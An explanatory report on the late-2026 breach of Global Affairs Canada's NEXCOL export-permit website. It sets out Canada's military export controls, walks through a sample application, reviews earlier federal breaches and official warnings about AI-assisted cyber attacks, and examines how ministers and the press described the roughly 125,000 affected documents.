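# The breach of Canada's export permit system for military goods, November and December 2026

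## Canada's export permits and the website that handles them

In late November 2026, Global Affairs Canada, the federal department for foreign affairs and trade, found that intruders had broken into New Export Controls Online (NEXCOL). Companies use this website to apply for permits to export weapons, military equipment and other controlled goods. The government disclosed the breach on 30 November and confirmed the next day that the intruders had stolen data. Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said the breach affected about 125,000 documents and about 4,600 people and organizations, according to The Canadian Press' *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026).

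### Why military goods need a permit

Under the Export and Import Permits Act, a company or person in Canada generally needs a permit from Global Affairs Canada to export anything on the Export Control List. The permit legally binds the holder to a specified item, quantity, destination country and recipient. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's 2026 outlook for the defence industry, emailing a drawing to a foreign engineer also counts as an export, and storing technology in the cloud can count if there is more than a remote possibility that someone outside Canada could examine it in usable form.

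The list has eight groups, numbered 1 to 9 because the government repealed Group 8 in 2006. Group 2, the munitions list, covers goods and technology "specially designed or modified for military use", including armoured vehicles, firearms, software and spare parts. Group 9 is a subset of Group 2 for complete weapons: tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft, warships, missiles and small arms. Most of the other groups cover items that also have civilian uses. Group 1 covers general dual-use goods, Groups 3 and 4 nuclear items, Group 6 missile technology, and Group 7 chemicals and biological agents. Group 5 covers a variety of items, including American-made goods, some space equipment and, since 2024, quantum computers and advanced chipmaking technology. Canada agreed most of these entries with other countries in bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states negotiate common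 control lists.

For military goods, the Minister of Foreign Affairs must apply a test from the Arms Trade Treaty, which Canada joined in September 2019. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Annual Report on Strategic Goods and Technologies* for 2025, the minister must consider whether the export would undermine peace and security. The minister must also consider whether someone could use the item to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, a terrorist or organized-crime offence under the treaties Canada has signed, or serious violence against women and children. If a "substantial risk" of any of these remains after mitigation, the minister must refuse the permit.

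Parliament did not define "substantial risk". The department reads it as a direct and foreseeable risk that the specific item would lead to one of the listed harms, which is a narrower test than whether the buyer's government has a poor record in general. An exporter can sometimes get a risky application approved by adding assurances from the buyer or checks after delivery, but only if these bring the risk below the threshold. Officials also consider sanctions, weapons of mass destruction, and the chance that the goods will reach someone other than the stated buyer.

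Officials need more than a part number to apply that test. They have to know who will receive the item, who will use it and what it can do, so an application is usually a detailed file.

### From EXCOL to NEXCOL

The department has accepted these files online for two decades. The first website, Export Controls Online (EXCOL), was due to replace a permit tracking system from 1988 on 31 March 2006, according to the Export Controls Division's archived page *Export Controls Online (EXCOL)*. Global Affairs Canada calls NEXCOL a "next generation upgrade" of that site.

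Global Affairs Canada probably replaced EXCOL with NEXCOL between July 2019 and December 2022. Its *Export and brokering controls handbook* (2019) lists the technical requirements for EXCOL as of July 2019, which still included Internet Explorer 6 to 8 or Netscape. The department last updated its *WalkMe content guide for New EXCOL* (2022), a set of on-screen instructions for the new site, in December 2022. Global Affairs Canada's *Export Controls Online (NEXCOL)* gives 31 March 2006 as the start of NEXCOL, but that is plainly EXCOL's launch date carried over to the new name. Amendments that took effect in June 2023 aligned the Export Permits Regulations with information that applicants already had to enter in NEXCOL, according to a notice that the customs broker Willson International reproduced in *Amendments to the Export Permits Regulations*.

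Global Affairs Canada describes its 2025 work on the site as "incremental" in its annual report. It moved the whole procedure for voluntary disclosures online, so exporters who discover that they have broken the export rules now report themselves through NEXCOL. It also let exporters upload one document to report several shipments. Both changes reduce paperwork, but they also widen the range of material that passes through a single website.

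### One application, step by step

Prairie Strut, an invented company in Winnipeg, makes landing-gear actuators for a military transport aircraft. A repair firm in Chile orders twenty to install on Chilean air force planes. Each actuator contains an American valve covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the United States' controls on military technology.

Before it applies, Prairie Strut must have registered with the Controlled Goods Program, a separate federal scheme for companies that possess, examine or transfer military goods inside Canada. Global Affairs Canada cannot issue the permit without proof of registration or an exemption. The company also needs a business number from the tax agency and a client number from Global Affairs Canada. Global Affairs Canada recommends on the NEXCOL home page that exporters open an account, which lets them copy data from earlier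 permits, track applications and store a list of foreign customers. A company can apply without an account but has fewer options.

The applicant then goes through eight screens in NEXCOL: general information, applicant, exporter, consignee, items, documents, distribution and confirmation. Global Affairs Canada wrote most of its handbook for the old site, but its user guide refers NEXCOL applicants to the handbook for advice on what to enter, so those instructions still apply.

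On the first screen, Prairie Strut marks the export as permanent and describes in plain language what it is selling and what the buyer will do with it. The screen also has a box for comments that only permit officers see and that do not appear on the permit.

The consignee screen takes more thought because the consignee and the end user can be different parties. The consignee is the foreign party that imports the goods, here the repair firm. The end user is whoever will use them for their intended purpose. In a repair, that is normally the owner of the item being repaired, here the Chilean air force. If the Chilean firm had been building new aircraft, it would have been the end user. Global Affairs Canada also expects exporters to vet their customers, and its handbook lists warning signs such as an offer to pay in cash, an odd shipping route, more spare parts than the stated use would need,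 or a customer who seems not to understand the product. An exporter with suspicions should include them in the application.

On the items screen, the company lists each product on its own line with its name, part number and the machine it belongs to, and states the value in Canadian dollars. A shipment may not exceed the value on the permit, so the department lets applicants assume an exchange rate up to 15 percent above the real one to leave a margin.

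Prairie Strut must then attach at least one technical document, such as a drawing or data sheet, and at least one end-use assurance. The best-known assurance is an end-use certificate, in which the government of the destination country accepts responsibility for keeping the goods from being diverted. If the company cannot get one, a signed statement from the repair firm will generally do. The statement must be on letterhead, be no more than six months old, and give the signatory's name, title, telephone number and email address. For the American valve, the company must also attach a copy of the US State Department's authorization. NEXCOL lets applicants click past the documents screen without attaching anything, but the department returns incomplete applications unprocessed.

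The table below lists what the handbook asks of an ordinary export application.

| Part of the application | What the applicant supplies | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Name, address, contact details, client number; business number for companies; Canadian residence | Yes |
| Exporter | The same details if it is a different party, with the address the goods leave from; it may be non-resident | Yes |
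| Consignee | Name, full address and contact details of each foreign recipient | Yes |
| End user | Identity of the party that will use the goods | Yes, if it is not the consignee |
| Export type | Permanent or temporary | Yes |
| Overall description | The goods and their end use in plain language | Yes |
| Each item | Name, part or model number, purpose, quantity, value, share of US content, country of manufacture, Export Control List number | Yes; NEXCOL accepts "unknown" for the list number |
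| Special features | Design for military, space or nuclear use; encryption | Where they apply |
| Comments and supplementary information | Shipping date, reasons for urgency, contractual roles | No |
| Technical document | Drawings, data sheets, manuals or component lists | Yes, at least one |
| End-use assurance | End-use certificate or statement, international import certificate, or import licence | Yes, at least one |
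| US export authorization | State Department licence, agreement or exemption | Yes, for goods with controlled US content |
| Proof of legal import | Import licence or equivalent | Yes, for firearms, their components and ammunition |
| Commercial papers | Covering letter, contract, purchase order, invoice, letter of credit | No, though the department strongly recommends a covering letter |

Once Prairie Strut submits, NEXCOL generates a reference number and the file goes to a permit officer. Technical staff first determine which entry on the control list covers the actuators. Chile is not among the 31 destinations that Canada treats as lower risk, so the officer will probably consult people outside the export controls bureau, including regional, human rights and security specialists in the department, the embassy in Santiago, the Department of National Defence and perhaps other agencies. They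 ask whether an order of twenty actuators fits the size of the fleet, whether anyone named in the file has a history of illicit procurement, and whether the sale would bring a new capability into a conflict. The department aims to finish cases that need outside consultation within 40 working days and other cases within 10. In 2025 it met the 40-day target 87.3 percent of the time and the 10-day target 93.5 percent of the time.

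If the minister, or an official acting on the minister's policy direction, approves the sale, Prairie Strut gets a permit that normally runs for up to two years, or up to five with a long-term contract. The company then continues to use the website, because holders of Group 2 permits usually have to report every quarter what they have shipped, even if they shipped nothing. They must keep their records for six years after the permit expires. The department keeps the information it collects for at least two years after its last administrative use, so records of a single sale can stay in government files for most of a decade.

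### The 2025 figures

Press accounts of the breach cite 5,724 export permit applications, nearly 3,500 of them for munitions. Both figures are right, and both come from Global Affairs Canada's annual report. They count the applications that exporters submitted between 1 January and 31 December 2025. The exact number for Group 2 is 3,492, or 61 percent. Another ten applications for complete weapons appear under Group 9, because the department assigns each application to one group only and Group 9 takes precedence, so the full military count is 3,502. (The group rows in the department's table add up to 5,725. The slip is too small to matter.)

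The figures count applications rather than permits. By the end of the year the department had issued 4,663 permits from these applications, 3,036 of them in Group 2. The figures exclude requests to amend existing permits and the 17 applications for brokering permits, which cover arms deals that Canadians arrange between two foreign countries. Most importantly, they cover only one year, so the 5,724 total is a poor guide to how much NEXCOL held when the intruders got in. From 2021 to 2025 the department processed 24,161 export permit applications, each of which should have come with at least two documents.

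Refusals are rare. By year's end, the minister or officials had refused 11 of the 2025 applications, all in Group 2. Including older applications, they refused 31. The department returned 377 applications as incomplete or inconsistent, and 411 were withdrawn, more than half of them because the exporter did not need an individual permit.

The annual report gives totals by country and by type of goods, such as $404 million in military exports to Saudi Arabia and $372 million to Germany. It omits the names of exporting companies, the value of individual contracts and the details of specific technologies. The department protects these details as commercially confidential, but the applications in NEXCOL contain them.

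### The American gap

Prairie Strut would ordinarily not need a permit to sell the same actuators to a customer in Texas. Canada and the United States have reciprocal defence trade arrangements, which grew out of a 1956 agreement on sharing defence production, and Canada exempts most Group 2 exports to the United States. Exporters still need permits for prohibited firearms, ammunition for police or military use, munitions such as bombs, rockets and missiles, and the complete weapons in Group 9. They also need permits for nuclear items and some goods in Groups 5, 6 and 7. For some firearms and Group 9 weapons, they can use a general permit, open to all residents who notify the department, instead of applying for an individual one.

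In 2025 the department issued 151 permits for military exports to the United States, compared with 531 for the United Kingdom. Many Canadian sales to American buyers may therefore have involved no application in NEXCOL. The system still holds information about American technology, in the State Department authorizations that exporters like Prairie Strut attach to their applications when they sell to third countries.

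### Who does what

Global Affairs Canada reviews applications, issues permits and runs NEXCOL, the breached system. The Department of National Defence advises on applications but does not decide them. It also assesses the government's own gifts and sales of surplus arms, such as the 10,500 pistols donated to Ukraine in 2025, and keeps the records of those transfers itself.

Two other bodies became involved because of the intrusion, though neither handles permits. The Office of the Chief Information Officer, part of the Treasury Board Secretariat, coordinates the response to cyber incidents across the federal government. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, or Cyber Centre, helps defend federal networks and is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency.

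## Earlier breaches and the warnings of autumn 2026

The NEXCOL breach was at least the third intrusion that Global Affairs Canada had disclosed since January 2022. In the autumn of 2026, the government had also been warning Canadian organizations that attackers were using AI to break into websites and other internet-facing systems. It published one of these warnings less than a week before the department discovered the breach.

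### The intrusions of 2022 and 2023–24

The government detected the first intrusion on 19 January 2022 and announced it five days later. The Treasury Board Secretariat said the department's critical services were working, but some internet-based services were unavailable while staff contained the attack. It had no indication that the intruders had reached other departments. It did not say when the intruders got in, what they saw or who they were.

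Three weeks later, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, a group of MPs and senators with access to classified material, published a review of federal cyber defences that it had written before the January intrusion. The review mainly criticized the government for leaving many smaller agencies and Crown corporations outside the strong central defences it had built. The review recommended extending the Treasury Board's cyber security rules and the Communications Security Establishment's network sensors to as many federal organizations as possible.

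Central management did not prevent the second intrusion at Global Affairs Canada, which involved a virtual private network managed by Shared Services Canada, the government's central IT agency. Employees used this encrypted connection to reach internal systems from outside the office. CBC News, citing internal emails, reported that the department's systems were vulnerable from 20 December 2023 until 24 January 2024, when the department cut off remote access. The intruders may have been inside for only part of that time. According to CBC, the breach affected at least two internal drives and the emails, calendars and contacts of many employees. The department confirmed on 30 January that someone had gained unauthorized access to personal information about users of its network, including employees.

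In August 2025 an attacker reached federal data through a contractor, 2Keys Corporation. The company supplied multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password, for accounts at the Canada Revenue Agency, Employment and Social Development Canada and the Canada Border Services Agency. The government said that September that a routine software update had created a weakness in the service. Between 3 and 15 August the attacker took phone numbers linked to Revenue Agency and Employment and Social Development accounts and email addresses linked to Border Services accounts, then texted some of the numbers a link to a fake government website. The government said it had no sign that the attacker had obtained more sensitive information.

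### What the Cyber Centre was seeing

The Cyber Centre responded to 3,216 cyber security incidents in the twelve months to 31 March 2026, according to the *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026*. Of these, 1,528 affected federal institutions. The total does not show how many attackers got in or took anything.

The Cyber Centre identified 1,094 of the federal incidents itself and then notified the institution, while institutions reported the other 434. The gap is partly by design, because the Cyber Centre runs sensors on federal systems to detect and block attacks, but it also means that a federal institution was often not the first to know about a problem on its own network.

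The agency was still working on the problems that the parliamentarians' review had described four years earlier. It said it was encouraging departments and Crown corporations to apply the Treasury Board's cyber security direction consistently and helping them sign up for services such as the sensors. This work had given it "valuable insight into departmental gaps", but the agency did not name the departments.

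The agency also described a case in which prompt patching would not have been enough. In July 2025 Microsoft disclosed a set of flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, affecting servers that organizations run themselves. These were zero-day flaws, which attackers could use before a fix was available. The Cyber Centre, which coordinated the federal response, found that attackers had used them to enter networks, move between systems and take sensitive data, in some cases weeks before Microsoft's disclosure. It told organizations to install the patch and also replace their keys and login credentials, since an intruder who had already copied the keys could otherwise come back.

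Foreign governments remained a concern. In 2025 the Cyber Centre identified a phishing campaign against federal institutions. Phishing uses deceptive messages to steal logins or plant malicious software. Intelligence staff identified the tools involved, and the agency then disrupted the attackers' infrastructure.

### June to October 2026

The warnings about AI became more urgent after the period covered by the annual report. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement on frontier AI models, the most capable available. They expected these models to transform attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned on 24 June that AI could produce more convincing scams, help less skilled attackers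 carry out sophisticated attacks, and find several weaknesses that an attacker could combine to get into a system.

In September the Cyber Centre warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack internet-accessible industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. The campaign affected energy, water, chemical and food facilities, among others.

On 29 September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026) in response to reports of suspicious activity on publicly accessible websites, including the government's. The reports included suspected activity by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a series of actions with little human direction. The Cyber Centre did not say who made the reports or which websites they concerned. It said it had "no indication"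 that anyone had compromised government systems at that time, and that public websites routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests.

Officials have not publicly linked this activity to the NEXCOL breach. The Cyber Centre mentioned the September reports in a later advisory, which it published before Global Affairs Canada discovered the intrusion. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), issued on 30 November, concerns unauthorized activity that the government had detected over "the past several weeks" and does not mention the September reports. An attacker could have examined NEXCOL in September and returned later, but the timing alone is weak evidence of this because government websites receive such requests all the time.

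Artificial Intelligence Minister Evan Solomon said on 21 October that the government had temporarily taken down some websites because of a security risk, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some government websites taken down in response to security risk* (2026).

### The October bulletin and the November advisory

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then published two documents on similar subjects. Its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), on agentic AI, appeared on 25 October. Its advisory, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), followed late on 20 November, Ottawa time. Press reports that date the advisory to October have probably confused it with the bulletin.

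The advisory deals with offensive security tools, which are software for attacking computer systems. Many of these tools have a legitimate use, since companies hire testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses to fix. Criminals and spies can use the same software without permission. Developers have now added AI to some of these tools, which reduces the work and expertise an attack requires.

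An attacker usually looks for systems reachable from the internet, tries to get into one, explores the network behind it and seeks an account with wider powers. In a conventional attack, a person has to interpret the results of each stage and decide how to carry out the next. The Cyber Centre said in its bulletin that none of the techniques was new, but that an AI-enabled tool could link them, automate them and repeat them against many targets.

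The bulletin's main example was ARTEX, an AI-enabled framework that a group known as Storm-0940 had used against hundreds of organizations. Microsoft, which reported the campaign, described the group as Chinese. In the fastest cases, the group went from selecting a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. The bulletin gave no average time.

The Cyber Centre said in both documents that attacks were "not yet fully autonomous" and that humans still chose the targets, set the objectives and oversaw the work. Machines were doing more of the steps between those decisions, which left defenders less time to respond. In the advisory, the Cyber Centre said that finding and exploiting weaknesses could now take minutes instead of days or weeks.

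According to the advisory, about 46 percent of the servers and other infrastructure that the Cyber Centre had found running such tools worldwide was linked to ARTEX, 28 percent to a tool called CyberStrikeAI and 14 percent to one called PentAGI. These shares do not measure how many attacks each tool was used in. ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its source code on 8 October 2026, but by then people had copied the project more than 12,000 times. Some of these people were presumably researchers or defenders. The developer could not recall the copies, and the Cyber Centre told organizations to expect the tool to remain in circulation.

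When the advisory came out, servers running ARTEX had been directing activity at Canadian organizations in multiple sectors for several months, and the activity was continuing. The Cyber Centre had not attributed it to anyone, and cautioned that being targeted did not mean an organization had been breached.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a similar pattern, with "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed, but the weaknesses involved were not new and the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. The agency partly attributed the lower cost to cheap, capable AI models that anyone can download.

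### What the Cyber Centre advised

The weaknesses were familiar, so most of the advice was too. The Cyber Centre listed eight general measures in its October bulletin and referred readers back to them in its November advisory. The table gives each measure and the reasoning behind it.

| Measure | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for administrators, remote access and other important accounts | A stolen password is not enough to log in, and a fake website cannot capture a reusable code |
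| Limit the access of users, applications and service accounts, which software uses to log in | An intruder who takes over one account can reach less |
| Review the access of third-party and shared cloud applications | A weakness at a supplier exposes less of the organization's data |
| Patch internet-facing systems promptly and remove services that are no longer needed | Automated searches find fewer known weaknesses |
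| Keep security logs and watch for unusual sign-ins, new credentials and changes in access | Staff can spot an intruder sooner and work out later what the intruder reached |
| Decide in advance who can isolate an account, application, network or service | Nobody has to seek approval while an attack is under way |
| Practise for incidents that unfold within hours rather than days | Staff find out beforehand which procedures are too slow |
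| Separate important systems and keep tested backups offline or otherwise protected | An intrusion is harder to spread, and the organization can restore lost data |

Some of these measures matter more than others for a website like NEXCOL. Exporters need to reach it from their own offices, so Global Affairs Canada cannot take it off the internet. The department can patch the site, monitor it and limit how much an intruder could read. Backups would help it recover from an attack that destroyed its files, but would not stop someone from copying them.

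In October the Cyber Centre also said that much of the AI-enabled activity was "noisy enough" for sophisticated defenders to notice, but that attacks would probably become more targeted and less visible. It warned that decisions which had once allowed time for discussion might soon have to be made within minutes.

These were general warnings to every organization with systems on the internet. They identified the kind of attack the government should expect but did not single out NEXCOL or a particular flaw in it. Global Affairs Canada learned of the breach on 25 November, according to its *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026).

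### The Treasury Board's direction to departments

The government had also addressed AI in instructions to its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 30 November statement linked to the *Direction on Government of Canada Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Era*. The statement did not include the direction's date, its requirements for departments or any deadlines.

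The direction is a Security Policy Implementation Notice. The Government of Canada's *Security Policy Implementation Notice (SPIN)* (2025) lists only five of these notices, the first from 2017. The latest, from October 2025, concerns encryption that could withstand quantum computers. This version of the index is dated 9 October 2025 and does not include the AI direction, so the Secretariat probably issued it between then and 30 November 2026.

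Departments already had related instructions in *Improving GC Cyber Security Health* (2024), a Government of Canada notice that took effect on 14 August 2024. The notice reinforced requirements in the government's existing security and digital policies. Its aims were to reduce the number of ways into federal systems "as soon as possible", to have departments "aggressively remediate" vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, and to improve information about which systems each department had and where they were vulnerable. It covered federal information systems, which would ordinarily include NEXCOL.

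At least one department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, has published a check of its own work against the 2024 notice, the *Audit of Cyber Security (Security Policy Implementation Notice)*. No public record shows whether NEXCOL complied with that notice or with the newer direction on AI. Compliance would matter most if the intruders used a flaw that already had a patch. If they used an unknown flaw, as attackers did with SharePoint in 2025, a fully patched site could still have been open to them, and the damage would have depended more on how quickly staff noticed and how much data the intruders could reach.

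## From discovery to confirmed theft, 25 November to 1 December

Global Affairs Canada found the intrusion into NEXCOL in November, but the government did not confirm until 1 December that intruders had taken data from its networks. In the six days between, officials and ministers released information piece by piece and used different words for what had happened. Some news reports combined their remarks, which probably led to the claim that hackers stole "at least" 125,000 files.

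### Discovery and repair, 25 to 28 November

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer later said that the government had detected unauthorized activity on federal networks over several weeks. Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said that officials uncovered the NEXCOL breach after this activity was detected, and that Global Affairs Canada "became aware" of the breach on Wednesday, 25 November.

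"Became aware" could mean that the department's own staff found the breach or that another agency told them. An outside tip would have been ordinary, since the Cyber Centre finds most of the federal incidents it handles before the affected institution does.

Officials did not say how long after detecting the wider activity they found the breach of NEXCOL. The department may have learned of the breach weeks after the first signs if officials were following a single intruder, or within hours of the break-in if the activity was a series of separate incidents.

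In October 2025, Canada's Auditor General found that the agencies protecting much of the federal network had no complete, current inventory of the systems and devices they were supposed to defend. *Canada Cyberattack* (Quintet, 2026), an article for the technology site iPhone in Canada, reports that poor information sharing had also delayed the response to an attack in January 2024. It adds that there was no evidence these gaps caused the NEXCOL breach.

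The department took NEXCOL offline to add protections and test them, and restored all services on Saturday, 28 November. Anand did not say when the outage began. If the department shut the site down on the day it learned of the breach, exporters could not use it for about three days.

For the next two days, companies could file applications through the website, but the government had not yet announced the breach. New applications were not necessarily at risk, because the department had just secured and tested the site. But companies with older files in the system had no public warning that an intruder might have read them.

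### The two statements of 30 November

The government made its announcement in two statements on the evening of Monday, 30 November. CTV News first published a story on the activity at 9:30 p.m. Eastern time.

The Office of the Chief Information Officer described a problem across the government without naming any system. Anand described the breach of one system and linked to the office's statement for background. A company that read only the office's statement would not have learned that the intruders had reached export permit files. The table shows what each statement covered.

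| Subject | Office of the Chief Information Officer | Anand |
|---|---|---|
| System involved | "Networks", with no system named | NEXCOL |
| Timing | Detections over several weeks | Department aware on 25 November |
| Cause | "Appears" to be malicious actors using AI-enabled tools | Nearly identical wording, applied to the wider activity |
| Other victims | Similar incidents elsewhere in Canada and abroad | No mention |
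| Service interruptions | Public websites might go offline temporarily for security patches | NEXCOL had been offline; full service back on 28 November |
| Notice to those affected | The responsible department would notify them "as quickly as possible" | Officials received instructions that day to contact "impacted users" |
| Number affected | No mention | No mention |
| Whether intruders took data | No mention | No mention |
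| Date and method of entry | No mention | No mention |
| Identity of the intruders | No mention | No mention |

Neither statement mentioned theft, but the office allowed for the possibility by promising to notify people and organizations "where the government determines" that the activity had affected their information. Anand's order to contact affected users suggests that the department had begun to identify whose files were involved, though she gave no number. Both statements also offered general reassurances about the strength of the government's defences but did not explain how an intruder had got past them.

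At 10:08 p.m., The Canadian Press reported in *Federal government detects potential AI-powered cyberthreat* (2026) that the office had not said which systems were affected or whether there had been a data breach.

### Tuesday, 1 December

The first reports on Tuesday were based only on the two statements. At 10:16 a.m. Eastern, the technology news site BetaKit published Nichols (2026), *AI-assisted cyberattack appears to have breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. The headline was more cautious about the breach than Anand, who had stated it as fact and used "appears" only for the cause of the wider activity.

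The security news site The Hacker News also reported the breach that day, before it had confirmation of theft. According to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Got Into Canada’s Military Export Permit System* (2026), which summarized that report, the government had confirmed unauthorized access to NEXCOL but had not said what the intruders saw or took, which other systems they reached or who they were. The government had also given no evidence for its claim about AI.

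Prime Minister Mark Carney went further that morning, telling reporters on Parliament Hill that there had been "some data compromise" and that the government would contact the affected "entities". *Canada targeted in cyberattack, PM Carney says some data compromised* (Caruso-Moro, 2026) reports that he did not say who these were or what kind of data was involved. He must have spoken before 10:47 a.m., when ABC News published the remark in an Associated Press story, *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* (2026).

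Defence Minister David McGuinty was the first minister reported as saying that the intruders had stolen data. By 12:24 p.m., his statement had replaced Carney's remark at the top of the Associated Press story, *Canada confirms gov’t data stolen in cyberattack* (2026), so he probably spoke after Carney. The agency paraphrased McGuinty, so "stolen" may not have been his own word. He was also talking about government networks in general. He said officials were still assessing how many people were affected and had temporarily shut several websites, including a military recruitment site.

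Readers of Bot Mutiny's *Canada AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026), a blog post based on an earlier Associated Press report, could have missed the change. The post was last updated just before 3 p.m. and still said, as had been true on Monday night, that the government had not disclosed whether the attackers stole any information.

The ministers spent much of the day on the wider threat. Carney said threats of this type would increase "because of the developments in AI" and that governments now had to apply fixes much faster. He said this work often led to "some denial of service or suspension of service". He was describing outages that the government causes itself while it installs patches, not denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a website with traffic.

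McGuinty cited similar incidents in Europe and the United States. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said the day before that AI tools enabled an attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department. Artificial Intelligence Minister Evan Solomon said attackers were using AI "to help find faults in systems". He pointed to Carney's proposal for an international technology stability board, which would help countries coordinate how they test advanced AI systems, decide when the systems are safe to release and report safety incidents.

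### Anand's figures

Anand gave the first numbers that evening in a signed update. She posted it on X shortly after 7 p.m. Eastern, according to *Anand* (2026) in the Palliser Post, an Alberta news site. Reporters probably received the text earlier, because a Canadian Press story updated at 6:31 p.m. included the figures. CTV News had them two minutes later, in *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026).

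Anand wrote that officials had identified "approximately 4,600 individuals or organizations" affected through the breach, and that approximately 125,000 documents from the system had been affected. Both figures were provisional, since she qualified them with "at this point" and promised more information as it became available. According to the update, the department had directly contacted everyone affected, and Anand would raise collective responses to cyber threats at a meeting of NATO foreign ministers on Wednesday.

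Anand's description of the event had changed since Monday, 30 November, when she called it a "cyber security breach". That term could mean simply that someone had got into the system. In the longest published quotation from the new statement, in IANS's *Canada says 125,000 govt files affected in cyber breach* (2026), the department is notifying people of "the data breach". With that wording, the department acknowledged that the intrusion involved the information inside the system.

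IANS, an Indian news agency, made two probable errors in the same story. It dated the statement to Wednesday, although Canadian outlets had published the figures on Tuesday evening. It also said that the breach "occurred" on 25 November. Anand had said only that the department became aware of the breach that day, and the intruders could have entered earlier.

The figure of 4,600 combines people and organizations, and Quintet noted that the department had not given a separate count for businesses. Anand also did not explain what made someone "affected". The term might cover only the applicants whose files were involved, or also other people named in those files.

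She did not define "document" either, or say how many documents NEXCOL holds, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the system was affected. The 125,000 documents would average about 22 for each of the 5,724 export permit applications from 2025, or about five for each of the 24,161 from 2021 to 2025. The second figure is closer to the required minimum of two attachments, so the affected documents probably go back more than one year. This is only a rough estimate, because NEXCOL also handles import permits and certificates, and some applications have far more attachments than others.

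### "Affected", "compromised" and "stolen"

News organizations repeated the figure of 125,000 with different qualifiers and verbs. "About", "some" and "roughly" mean the same as Anand's "approximately", but "more than" and "at least" do not, because an approximate figure may be slightly too high.

A breach is an unauthorized entry. "Affected" is the broadest term, and can mean that an intruder copied, opened or changed a document, or only that the intruder could have reached it. "Compromised" usually means that the owner can no longer rely on a document being secret or unaltered. "Stolen" means that the intruder took a copy.

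The table compares Anand's wording with that of seven news reports. The last two rows come from reports published after 1 December: Associated Press' *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026), as the trade site SecurityWeek summarized it, and Trinh (2026), *Why some defence companies feel exposed after the AI Cyberattack on Canada*.

| Source | How it gave the number | What happened to the documents |
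|---|---|---|
| Anand's update | "Approximately" 125,000 | "Affected" |
| The Canadian Press | "Some" 125,000 | "Affected" |
| Caruso-Moro and Niari, article | "Roughly" 125,000 | "Compromised" |
| Caruso-Moro and Niari, headline | "More than" 125,000 | "Compromised" |
| Palliser Post | "About" 125,000 | "Reached" |
| IANS | "Approximately" 125,000 | "Compromised" |
| Quintet | "At least" 125,000 | "Stolen" |
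| Associated Press, SecurityWeek's summary | 125,000 | Included in the data "stolen" |
| Trinh | 125,000 | "Accessed"; 4,600 people or businesses "had data stolen" |

Anand's own words support "approximately 125,000 documents affected", not "more than" or "at least", although she left room for the count to rise by saying "at this point". Quintet credited Reuters with reporting the statement, but Quintet's quotations from her contain neither "at least" nor "stolen".

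The claim that intruders stole 125,000 documents combines remarks by two ministers. McGuinty spoke of theft from government networks but gave no amount and, in the published accounts, did not name NEXCOL. Anand wrote that 125,000 documents in NEXCOL were "affected". It is reasonable to conclude that the stolen data included documents from NEXCOL, because it was the only system that the government had publicly identified as breached. Neither minister said how many of the 125,000 documents the intruders copied.

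The difference between "accessed" and "stolen" is small for any document that an intruder opened, because a website displays a document by sending its contents to the visitor's computer, where they can be saved. The distinction matters for documents that an intruder could have opened but did not. The figure of 125,000 may be well above the number taken if officials counted every file within the intruders' reach, or close to it if they counted only files logged as leaving the system. Anand did not say which method officials used.

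### When and how the intruders got in

By the end of 1 December, the government had not said when the intruders entered NEXCOL, how long they stayed or how they got in.

Some accounts, including the Palliser Post's, said that attackers had been inside federal networks for weeks. The Office of the Chief Information Officer had said only that the government had detected unauthorized activity over the course of several weeks, which could describe several short intrusions as well as one long one. The office was also describing federal networks as a whole, so its statement does not show when the intruders entered NEXCOL. They could have done so months before 25 November or on that day.

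Anand said on 30 November that officials had taken steps to contain the incident and that the department had restored the site securely on 28 November. If the repairs worked, the intruders had lost access by 28 November. Without a date of entry, this does not show how long they had to search the files.

Officials' repeated references to patches are the best clue to the attackers' method. The office said on 30 November that websites might go offline while staff applied patches. Carney said the next day that "vulnerabilities worldwide" required a series of fixes, and McGuinty said the Communications Security Establishment was working with partners to investigate and apply them. This suggests that the attackers were exploiting software flaws, perhaps in widely used products, since the office also reported similar incidents elsewhere.

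That evidence concerns the wider activity. The department would have had good reason to patch the site even if the intruder had entered NEXCOL with a stolen password, through a supplier or from another federal system. Officials did not name a flaw or a product. They also did not say whether a patch had been available before the break-in, which would help to show whether the department could have prevented it.

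### Whether five days was a long delay

Global Affairs Canada became aware of the breach on 25 November, five days before the public announcement on 30 November. The Office of the Chief Information Officer linked its statement to the Government of Canada Cyber Security Event Management Plan, which covers the handling of such incidents. The office cited no deadline from the plan, and neither it nor Anand said whether the response had met one, so their statements do not show whether the delay broke government rules.

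The office's statement promised to notify people "as quickly as possible" once the government had determined that the activity affected their information, but it set no deadline. Officials did not say when they reached that conclusion about NEXCOL. Anand ordered the notices on 30 November, which may have been the same day, or five days later if officials already knew on 25 November.

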